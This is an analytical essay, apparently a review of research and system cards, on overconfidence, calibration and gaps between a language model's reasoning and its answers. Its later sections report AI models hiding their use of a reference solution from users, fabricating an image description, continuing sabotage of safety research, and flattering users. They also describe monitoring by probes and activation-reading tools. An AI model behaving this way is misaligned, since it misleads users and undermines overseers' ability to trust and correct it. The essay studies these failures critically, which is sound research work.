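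A model can also understate what it knows. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly identified lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but when the question began with "Do you know the answer?", it claimed not to know. One example doesn't establish how common this is.

### A reward for sounding sure

Raters who can't check an answer may take confidence as a sign of quality. An authoritative tone was among the better predictors of raters' choices in Sharma and colleagues' data. If two replies give the same answer and the more confident one scores higher, training makes the confident wording more probable, even if the model was unsure of the answer.

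Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They took replies from a standard benchmark and made two versions of each, adding a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for replies labeled as worse in the benchmark.

This shows a bias in reward models, but not necessarily in people. Ordinary comparison data seldom include numerical confidence scores, so the reward models were evaluating an unfamiliar kind of text. They may have treated "Confidence: 9" as a high grade for the answer.

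To correct the bias, the researchers trained the reward model further on the same sort of altered replies, so that it scored preferred replies higher when they stated high confidence and rejected replies higher when they stated low confidence. They then trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, adding a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Two of the runs differed only in whether the reward model had been corrected.

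The table gives results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without written reasoning. It estimates average confidence, which was not reported, by adding accuracy and ECE. This sum equals average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% | 0.59 |
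| PPO, no confidence requests | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests, original reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| PPO with requests, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% | 0.56 |

The policy trained with the original reward model apparently expressed near-certainty in almost every answer, and its stated confidence was almost useless for identifying which answers were right. The same calculation gives an average confidence of about 99 or 100 per cent on all six datasets. The corrected reward model gave a lower ECE on all six. This is strong evidence that a biased reward model can inflate stated confidence.

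It is weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does so. Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama 3 8B without written reasoning, the ECE fell on four of the six datasets. Implied confidence rose only slightly in each case, and accuracy usually rose more. The model was also highly overconfident after imitation alone. The prompts in standard PPO didn't ask for a numerical confidence score, so the training hardly ever rewarded one. Any change in these scores therefore had to carry over from other kinds of confident wording.

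### Measurements on newer models

Later studies disagree about which stage of training damages calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that training models to imitate instruction data damaged calibration significantly, especially when training ran longer, and that RLHF added little further damage. But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found the clearest damage after preference training. The base version and the version trained only by imitation were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

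The second study offers the training loss as an explanation. Imitation uses the same −ln q loss as pretraining, which rewards accurate probabilities, and DPO does not. The first study's result needs another explanation. A short or heavily penalised round of RLHF might barely change the probabilities, while long imitation on a narrow dataset can make a model overconfident about new questions even though its loss rewards accuracy.

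*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further by imitation, GRPO and DPO on the same data. The model's developer had finished its original training with GRPO, which the researchers blame for its poor calibration. Imitation restored well-calibrated confidence. More reinforcement learning narrowed the difference between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. But the training data also included exercises in judging answers, so imitation may have taught the model new confidence judgements instead of uncovering ones it already had.

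The most recent models in this literature with published figures are GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, two small models from OpenAI. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) asked them to label text and state their confidence. GPT-5-mini's ECE was 0.329 on a humour dataset and 0.624 on an emotion dataset, while GPT-5-nano's was 0.270 and 0.446. Using labelled examples to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a probability reduced all four ECEs to 0.031 or less.

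Even after that correction, the two models' confidence scored only slightly better on the humour dataset than a constant claim of 50 per cent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model that always claims 50 per cent scores 0.25. The two models scored 0.235 and 0.233. A well-chosen constant confidence would do as well if about 62 per cent (or about 38 per cent) of the labels were right. The models' confidence may therefore have contained little information even before the correction. We also can't tell from these figures what RLHF contributed, because there are no earlier versions of the same models for comparison.

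Some models' token probabilities may contain no useful information about whether their answers are correct. *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) found almost no relation between base Llama-3.2-3B's token probabilities and its correctness on grade-school maths problems, with a correlation of 0.035 (p = 0.114). If a chat version of such a model gives a wrong answer in confident language, that language does not conceal any doubt that was present in these probabilities. The Instruct version was better calibrated than the base model, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.28 against 0.65.

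Size alone probably doesn't explain this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when researchers measured probability over the meanings of answers, not their exact wording. The paper predicts good calibration for answers given without written reasoning, but grade-school maths usually takes several steps. A model that makes an early mistake can be almost certain of the final number that follows from it.

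### Paying a model to admit doubt

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If rewards caused the overconfidence, changing the rewards should reduce it.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward for giving it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for declining only when p is above one half. In a comparison run, declining also earned −1, which made answering the better choice at any p above zero.

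The researchers used GRPO in both runs. If a group contains one wrong output and one that declines to answer, the two-way reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from that group. With the three-way reward, the wrong output gets an advantage of −1 and the declining one gets +1, so declining becomes more likely. When a group also contains a correct answer, the three-way reward can make declining less likely, so the model isn't simply learning to refuse.

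The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, when the model could consult retrieved documents. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the correct and wrong answers from the total.

| Further training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Two-way task reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
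| Three-way task reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The researchers' truthfulness score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones, rose from 5.3 to 37.2 with the three-way reward. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with this reward declined to answer 84.5 per cent of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward nearly always answered wrongly.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. If that reward is *a*, answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right, *p*, exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. With *a* at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the threshold is 25, 50 and 75 per cent, and the model declined 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 per cent of the time. We would expect this increase if the model had usable information about its chance of being right and the reward determined how it acted on that information.

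These comparisons support the claim that a reward can suppress expressions of doubt, but they don't show that human feedback is responsible. The reward that nearly eliminated "I don't know" was an automatic check of correctness, whereas additional RLHF left the rate almost unchanged or, without retrieved documents, raised it from about 15 to 28 per cent. The success of the three-way reward alone would prove little about the cause of overconfidence, because a reward can teach a model to recognise its limits even if something else made it overconfident. The causal argument therefore depends on the contrast with the two-way reward.

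Declining is a yes-or-no choice. To train a model to state a calibrated percentage, developers can score its stated confidence s against the outcome c, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. With a reward of −(s − c)², the expected reward and its derivative are

$$R(s) = -p(1-s)^2 - (1-p)s^2, \qquad \frac{dR}{ds} = 2(p-s)$$

so the model earns most by stating s = p. The form of the reward matters. Leng and colleagues also tried adjusting the reward during training, without changing the reward model. With r̂ for the score of the reply without its confidence statement and r̄ for a running average of such scores, the new reward was

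$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Full confidence adds one point to a reply that scores one point above average and subtracts one from a reply that scores one point below. This formula reduced the ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.046, the best result of any method tested on that dataset. But the formula is linear in the stated confidence, so a model that fully optimised it would state only 0 or 100 per cent, depending on whether it expected an above-average score. The formula also compares confidence with a reward model's score rather than with whether the reply is correct.

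Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, used no outside judgement. Their models invented tasks and judged eight times whether each was feasible. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. After 30 rounds, consistency between the tasks a model generated and its later judgements of them had risen from 33.6 to 43.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.2 to 48.3 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On an external test of recognising unanswerable questions, F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, rose from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama and from 62.2 to 68.3 for Qwen.

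The external gains suggest that both models had some knowledge of their limits but applied it inconsistently. They provide little evidence about where the inconsistency came from, because Kale and Dhami started with models that had already been through post-training and compared each only with itself. The reward also has a weakness, since a model that was wrong about its abilities in the same way all eight times would receive the full reward. During training, the models began to favour very easy or needlessly complicated tasks on which agreement was easy to reach, and the researchers had to filter those out.

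## Records from frontier training and tests of released models

Outsiders can rarely examine the activations or training of the largest commercial models, so much of the evidence about them comes from system cards, the reports developers publish on their tests of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a model in training that kept writing an answer that contradicted its own reasoning.

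### A triangle with two areas

Opus 4.6 was asked for the area S of a triangle. It reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48 and remarked on it. It then multiplied −12 by −2, got 24, confirmed the result, and gave 48 as its final answer. It did this repeatedly. It wrote that it kept typing 48 by accident and that the answer was 24, then typed 48 again, and eventually wrote that a demon had possessed it. Its reply to the user included the correct step, S = 24, but put 48 in the final answer box.

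Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing". It often occurred on problems where the label that determined the reward was wrong, including the triangle problem. The correct area is 24, but training had given a higher reward for 48.

The fault was therefore a wrong label, and no rater needed to prefer 48, although Opus 4.6 also went through RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In this respect, the case resembles the experiment in which models learned to choose option A after working out a different answer. However, those models learned a rule that also affected new questions, while Opus 4.6 seems to have learned one answer to one problem. Anthropic did not see distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside training.

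### Where the 48 came from

Anthropic traced the 48 with an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to a particular output token. The graph led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had done any working. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. For one token in the problem statement, the oracle's description mentioned a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48.

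Both results suggest that the model had memorised 48, which makes it harder to say what its computed answer was. It was 24 if we go by the written reasoning, but 48 if we go by the activations during the problem statement. A probe trained to read the upcoming answer from those activations might have found no gap between the computed answer and the output. The model had two competing computations, one that recalled 48 and one that worked out 24, and it put the recalled answer in the box.

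The case resembles someone who keeps dialling a memorised wrong number while looking at the right one more than it resembles someone who knows the truth and says something else.

This analysis covers only one transcript. Anthropic does not report switching off the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then answer 24. Changing the numbers would also be informative. If the equation became −½S = −15, a model that recognised the problem by its wording might still write 48 instead of 30.

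When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 about answer thrashing, one instance of the model described it as something external to the model's reasoning overriding its computation. The 48 did come from outside the written reasoning, but the attribution graph shows that it came from the model's own features. The interview adds little to the evidence, because an interview answer is itself an output and the researchers had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances they interviewed.

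Internal signs of distress don't reliably identify this sort of conflict either. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but also in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. A feature for frustration was active while the model struggled with an integral, although there were no competing answers and every approach ended in the equation I = I.

### Thrashing without a wrong label

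Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview revised the explanation. Mythos Preview also thrashed between candidate answers during training, but some cases did not involve wrong labels. For example, the model would try to write a particular variable name in code and repeatedly write a different one. Anthropic concluded that the broader cause may be memorised sequences, which include memorised answers.

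This weakens the link between answer thrashing and rewards. A wrong label can make a model memorise a wrong answer, but models also memorise sequences during pretraining, which uses no reward. Anthropic doesn't say at which stage of training the model learned the variable names.

Anthropic estimates that the behaviour occurs in something like 0.01 per cent of transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview, about 70 per cent less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. The rate for Opus 4.6 would then have been around 0.03 per cent, or one transcript in 3,000. Fewer wrong labels could explain the decline, but so could any other difference between the two models' training.

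In most of these cases, the model still gives the correct response in the text the user sees. Occasionally it outputs something empty, such as a list with no items. The triangle case is atypical because the wrong answer reached the reply. Most answer thrashing is a conflict within the written reasoning, and the final output still matches the computed answer.

A related case from the same system card shows why such conflicts may be easy to miss. On one problem from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks taken from public software projects, Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution. It then submitted a patch containing the exact helper functions of the reference solution, which it had apparently memorised. If a memorised solution is correct, the grader accepts it and nobody has a reason to investigate. The same process becomes visible when the label is wrong, because the model's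 own answer then differs from the memorised one.

### Changes inside Opus 4.6 during post-training

Comparing one model at several points in its post-training shows more about the effect of rewards than a single transcript does. Anthropic compared checkpoints of Opus 4.6 to find the features whose activity changed most. On training tasks and tests that called for honesty about not knowing an answer, features related to uncertainty, misinformation and factual accuracy became more active. On tests of sycophancy, which often involve a user's unsupported claims, features related to scepticism about the supernatural became more active.

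If post-training had changed only the last step, in which the model turns its internal answer into text, we would expect few such changes. The results suggest that the earlier processing changed too, in the direction the developers wanted. However, a model that has learned to write sceptical replies also processes those replies as it writes them, and this alone may activate features for scepticism. Measuring the features at the end of the user's message, before the model has written anything, would avoid this problem.

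The researchers also inspected the features by hand and published the more notable and interpretable ones, so the examples may not be representative. The comparison does not separate the effects of RLHF from those of AI feedback or other parts of post-training.

### Unspoken reasoning about graders

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It describes white-box tests for a different kind of gap, in which the model's activations contain considerations that its text leaves out, such as the thought that someone is grading its work.

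The researchers ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training to look for signs of dishonesty, reward hacking and other problems. Another AI system then searched suspicious transcripts for places where the activations were inconsistent with the stated reasoning. It used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions in English.

In one transcript, Mythos 5 worked on a coding task in a repository whose history contained the reference solution. No rule prohibited looking at it. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the task was graded and that it would use the reference solution, but it justified its choices as ordinary engineering. At the point of this justification, the autoencoder produced a description of reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not like matching the grader. The model's final report to the user mentioned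 neither the reference solution nor the repository's history.

The final report omitted something the written reasoning had openly discussed, which anyone with access to both texts can verify. The evidence for a possible second gap, between the model's stated reason and its real one, is weaker because it depends on the autoencoder's description.

Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be hallucinations. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, such as a grader, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

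Another transcript comes closer to showing a computed answer that differs from the output. A user asked Mythos 5 about an image, but the conversation contained only a placeholder. The model described the image in detail and gave no sign of confusion. During this reply, the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication. The model had not used extended reasoning, so there was no written reasoning that could have revealed that it recognised the problem. If the descriptions are right, the model represented its reply as invented while writing it. The simulated shop experiment lacked this kind of evidence. But the autoencoder might also produce the word "fabricating" because the activations carry information about the placeholder, whether or not the model had connected the placeholder to its reply.

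#### Counting unspoken thoughts

The rate at which researchers find unspoken thoughts depends heavily on how they count them. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an activation oracle to estimate how often the model privately recognised a contrived blackmail scenario as a test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested it. Suppose that the oracle wrongly mentions a test on 2 per cent of tokens, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 50 tokens is

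$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

so the method would count a model that never thought about tests as aware in 64 per cent of transcripts. The true error rate may be much lower, and Anthropic did find that suppressing the model's representations of being tested reduced the measured rate substantially. That makes pure noise an unlikely explanation. It does not tell us how much of the remaining rate is real.

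Anthropic also measured Mythos 5's awareness of graders over the course of training. This awareness increased as training went on, differed between types of coding task, and was lower in deployment settings than in training. We would expect the increase if representing the grader helps a model earn rewards. In the vault example, the human simulator likewise succeeds by representing what the judge will believe. Awareness of a grader makes possible a gap in which the model computes one answer for itself and another for the grader. But awareness can exist without this gap, just as a student who thinks about the examiner may still give the answer they believe is correct.

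Anthropic never used the probes' scores directly as a training signal, although it sometimes corrected problems in training that the probes had revealed. Rewarding a model for low scores might have taught it to avoid detection, which would have made the probes' later readings less reliable.

#### An outside test of reasoning against outputs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested several of these models independently, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reproduces its findings. In one test, the institute placed each model in the middle of a task in which an AI system had already begun to undermine safety research. It then measured how often the model continued the sabotage and how often its reasoning and outputs were inconsistent:

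| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output differed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. If the last column also covers all of these samples, the model's reasoning and outputs differed in about 24 of them, so most of those 24 can't have involved continued sabotage.

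The rates vary almost tenfold among models from one developer, and they don't rise steadily from one release to the next. Training a large model with rewards therefore doesn't produce a fixed gap between reasoning and output. But the test covers what a model does in a staged research project, where a mismatch doesn't have to involve a question with a correct answer. The institute also cautions that every model could tell the institute's tests from real use when asked to.

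### Confident answers from an unsure model

Anthropic also found that Opus 5 surprisingly often sounded certain of answers it was unsure of. This is a gap between the model's stated confidence and some other measure of its confidence, but the executive summary gives neither the measure nor the number of cases. The meaning of the finding depends on the measure. Doubts in the written reasoning would show that the model had put its uncertainty into words and then left it out of the reply, while a low token probability would show only that other answers were nearly as likely.

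Two other tests of Opus 5 measure related behaviour, though neither establishes that the model was unsure of a particular answer. The first is AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model must answer from memory. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as zero. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was 11 per cent more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its rate of wrong answers was 6 per cent higher.

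If these are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 declined to answer about 17 points less often, and its net score was about 5 points higher. A model would produce this result if it answered those extra questions and got 11 in 17 right. The net score works like the three-way reward in *TruthRL*, so answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above one half, and 11 in 17 is about 65 per cent. The additional wrong answers may therefore reflect a reasonable policy for this scoring rule rather than a loss of self-knowledge. Opus 5 may also know more, in which case the extra correct answers and the extra wrong ones have different causes. In either case, a wrong answer given without a hedge looks the same to users as a right one.

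The second test, MASK, records what a model states as its belief, then checks whether the model contradicts that statement when a user or system prompt pressures it. On 904 prompts, Opus 5 contradicted itself slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, and less often than the other models in the comparison. The test detects inconsistency well, but it compares only outputs, so a model that had learned to give the same false answer in both conditions would pass.

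### A reward from users' ratings

None of these records isolates the effect of human feedback. The clearest case involving it in a deployed model is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and too ready to agree. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

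The account supports the claim that people's approval can push a model towards agreement, though OpenAI changed several things at once. It includes no measurements of the model's activations or token probabilities, so we can't tell whether the updated model still computed a less flattering answer but output a flattering one, or had come to compute the flattering answer.

### Correct reasoning, wrong letter

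Researchers outside the companies can examine models whose parameters are public. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, looked for reasoning-answer decoupling in three such models without training them on a flawed reward. Each model answered a question and then received eight successive objections in random order, none of which offered new evidence. Some expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), some appealed to feelings, majority opinion or expertise, and two suggested a specific wrong answer.

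After the user asked "Are you sure?" once, Qwen3-32B reconsidered a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. In its reasoning, it rejected A and correctly concluded that the answer was C, but it answered D in its reply to the user.

To count such cases, the researchers had a language model read each piece of reasoning, without the question or the correct answer, and identify the option it concluded. They then took the questions that a model had first answered correctly, found the first round in which its output was wrong, and checked whether the reasoning in that round still reached the correct answer. Qwen3-32B can run with its reasoning switched on or off, so they tested it both ways:

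| Questions | Reasoning mode | Changed to a wrong answer | Reasoning still correct at the first change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap. The last column rises steeply when reasoning is on, but it is a share of changed answers, and reasoning also makes changes much rarer. If the third column is a share of the questions the model first answered correctly, multiplying the two percentages gives the share of those questions on which correct reasoning came with a wrong output. That share was about 6 per cent with reasoning on and 4 per cent with it off for general knowledge, and about 9 and 5 per cent for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

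With reasoning on, ordinary mistakes, in which the reasoning didn't reach the correct answer either, fell from about 26 to 6 per cent on general knowledge and from about 32 to 9 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The number of mismatches rose slightly, but they made up half of the remaining changes mainly because so few ordinary mistakes were left. There is also less to compare with reasoning off, because the model writes no separate block of text that could disagree with its reply.

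Evidence from the other two models is thin because they seldom gave in. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons in a separate block, still had correct reasoning in 9 of 17 first changes on MMLU-Pro. The researchers had Google's Gemma 4 31B reason within its reply, and its reasoning was still correct in 2 of 9. Li and colleagues think that mismatches depend on having a separate block for reasoning. These results are consistent with that idea, but there are too few cases to establish it.

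A second judge, GPT-4o, read the reasoning in 100 of Qwen's mismatches. It identified the same answer as the first judge in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and identified a different answer in one. It always found a conclusion when the reasoning and output were both correct, so the reasoning in the mismatches was somewhat less definite than correct reasoning usually is. The researchers gave both judges the same text, cut to 6,000 characters. If the cut removed the end of a long piece of reasoning, neither judge could have detected a change of answer there.

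### Which distribution produced the letter?

To find where the wrong letter came from, Li and colleagues examined 80 mismatches in which Qwen3-32B had replied with a wrong letter. They measured the model's token probabilities directly after its reasoning, where an answer letter would come next. The correct letter was the most probable one in 84 per cent of the mismatches, with an average probability of 0.82. The researchers conclude that something between this position and the final output overrides the correct answer.

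That conclusion assumes that the distribution they measured is the one that produced the reply. A model generates each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. If that text was the same in both cases and the model always output its most probable token, the letter in the reply would be the one with the highest measured probability. In 84 per cent of the mismatches it was a different letter, so either the model chose its tokens partly at random or the text before the letter was different.

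Random choice of the answer letter could explain many of the mismatches. When the reasoning and the output were both correct, the correct letter had an average probability of 0.96. If every letter had been drawn at that probability, a wrong one would have appeared in 4 per cent of rounds, and at least once in eight rounds for about 28 per cent of questions. On general knowledge, the observed share of mismatches at the first change was only about 6 per cent.

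Many developers sample at a lower temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. At a temperature of 0.6, odds of 24 to 1 become about 200 to 1. A wrong letter would then appear in about 0.5 per cent of rounds, and at least once in eight rounds for about 4 per cent of questions, which is not far from the observed figure. This calculation is rough, because Li and colleagues don't state the temperature they used and it relies on averages across questions that differ. It still shows that a mismatch can occur with nothing overriding the answer. The researchers collected the cases in which the output was wrong, and these would include any errors caused by chance in sampling.

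The text before the letter may also have been different, since a reply can give an explanation first, and that explanation can change the answer. The researchers repeated the measurement with four openings for the reply, including the model's own, and the correct letter was the most probable in 84 to 91 per cent of cases, so the result doesn't depend on one artificial phrase. But the argument above applies most strongly to the model's own opening, because a measurement that exactly reproduced the text before the letter could disagree with the output only if the sampling was random.

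The researchers also measured 197 cases of the opposite mismatch, in which the reasoning was wrong and the output was right. The measured probabilities favoured the correct letter in only 1.5 per cent of these cases, even though the model had given that letter in its reply. In both kinds of mismatch, the probabilities followed the reasoning and failed to predict the reply. The 84 per cent figure is good evidence that the reasoning makes the correct letter likely if the letter comes next, but much weaker evidence that the model had settled on the correct answer when it wrote the wrong one.

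Li and colleagues suggest that attention to the user's wrong letter affects the output at a late stage. Mismatches were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a wrong letter, so the suggestion probably matters. But the researchers didn't measure attention, and the suggestion could instead give the wrong letter a modest probability, so that sampling sometimes selects it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by recording the probabilities while the model writes its reply, then redrawing the letter many times from the same position.

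#### When the output is the better guide

The researchers also tried to repair the mismatches by having the model write a new answer to match its reasoning whenever the reasoning and the output disagreed. This spoiled more answers than it corrected, which suggests that the reasoning was not more reliable than the output. On general knowledge, it corrected 13 per cent of the answers it was applied to and spoiled 56 per cent, and final accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19 per cent and spoiled 35 per cent.

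Li and colleagues explain this by noting that reasoning under pressure mentions both the correct option and the user's, so the new answer often picks up the wrong one. A simpler possibility is that in many of the disagreements the output was right and the reasoning was wrong, or seemed wrong to the judge, since a repair can spoil only an answer that was already right. The study's main figures cover only the mismatches in which the reasoning was correct, so a user who always trusted the reasoning over the answer might do worse.

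The study does not compare Qwen3-32B with the same model before its reinforcement learning. It shows that reasoning-answer decoupling can occur in a released model trained without a deliberately flawed reward, but it does not show whether human feedback, task rewards or imitation made the decoupling more common.

### Written reasoning as evidence

All these comparisons treat the conclusion of the written reasoning as the model's computed answer, which may be wrong because training can affect the reasoning too. Rewarding only the final output can still change the written reasoning, because the same parameters generate both. Anthropic has also acknowledged that it accidentally exposed some of its models' written reasoning to rewards during training.

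Reasoning can also be hard to read. Anthropic describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as denser, heavier in jargon and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. In an automated audit of about 3,200 investigations per model, Anthropic found that Opus 5's reasoning would less often surprise someone who had seen only the output than Opus 4.8's would, but was more often hard to follow. The two results may be connected, because a judge can't easily spot a surprising thought in text it can't follow.

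A correct answer somewhere in the reasoning is weaker evidence than a correct conclusion. A model that is guessing on a hard question may consider several answers, including the correct one, and finish with another. Calling this a lost answer assumes that the model had some stable reason to prefer it. Researchers can check by having the model continue many times from the point where the correct answer appeared. If most continuations keep the answer, the original loss was probably an accident of sampling. If most abandon it, the model may have been guessing, or further reasoning may reliably lead it away from an answer it had good grounds for. Researchers would need to know how confident the model was at that point to tell these apart.

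Tests that plant a hint in the prompt have a similar problem when the hint is correct. A model that answered wrongly at first may switch to the right answer because of the hint, or because it solved the question on its second attempt. If its reasoning never mentions the hint, that reasoning is misleading only if the hint caused the switch. Wrong hints are easier to interpret because a model is less likely to choose the suggested wrong option on its own.
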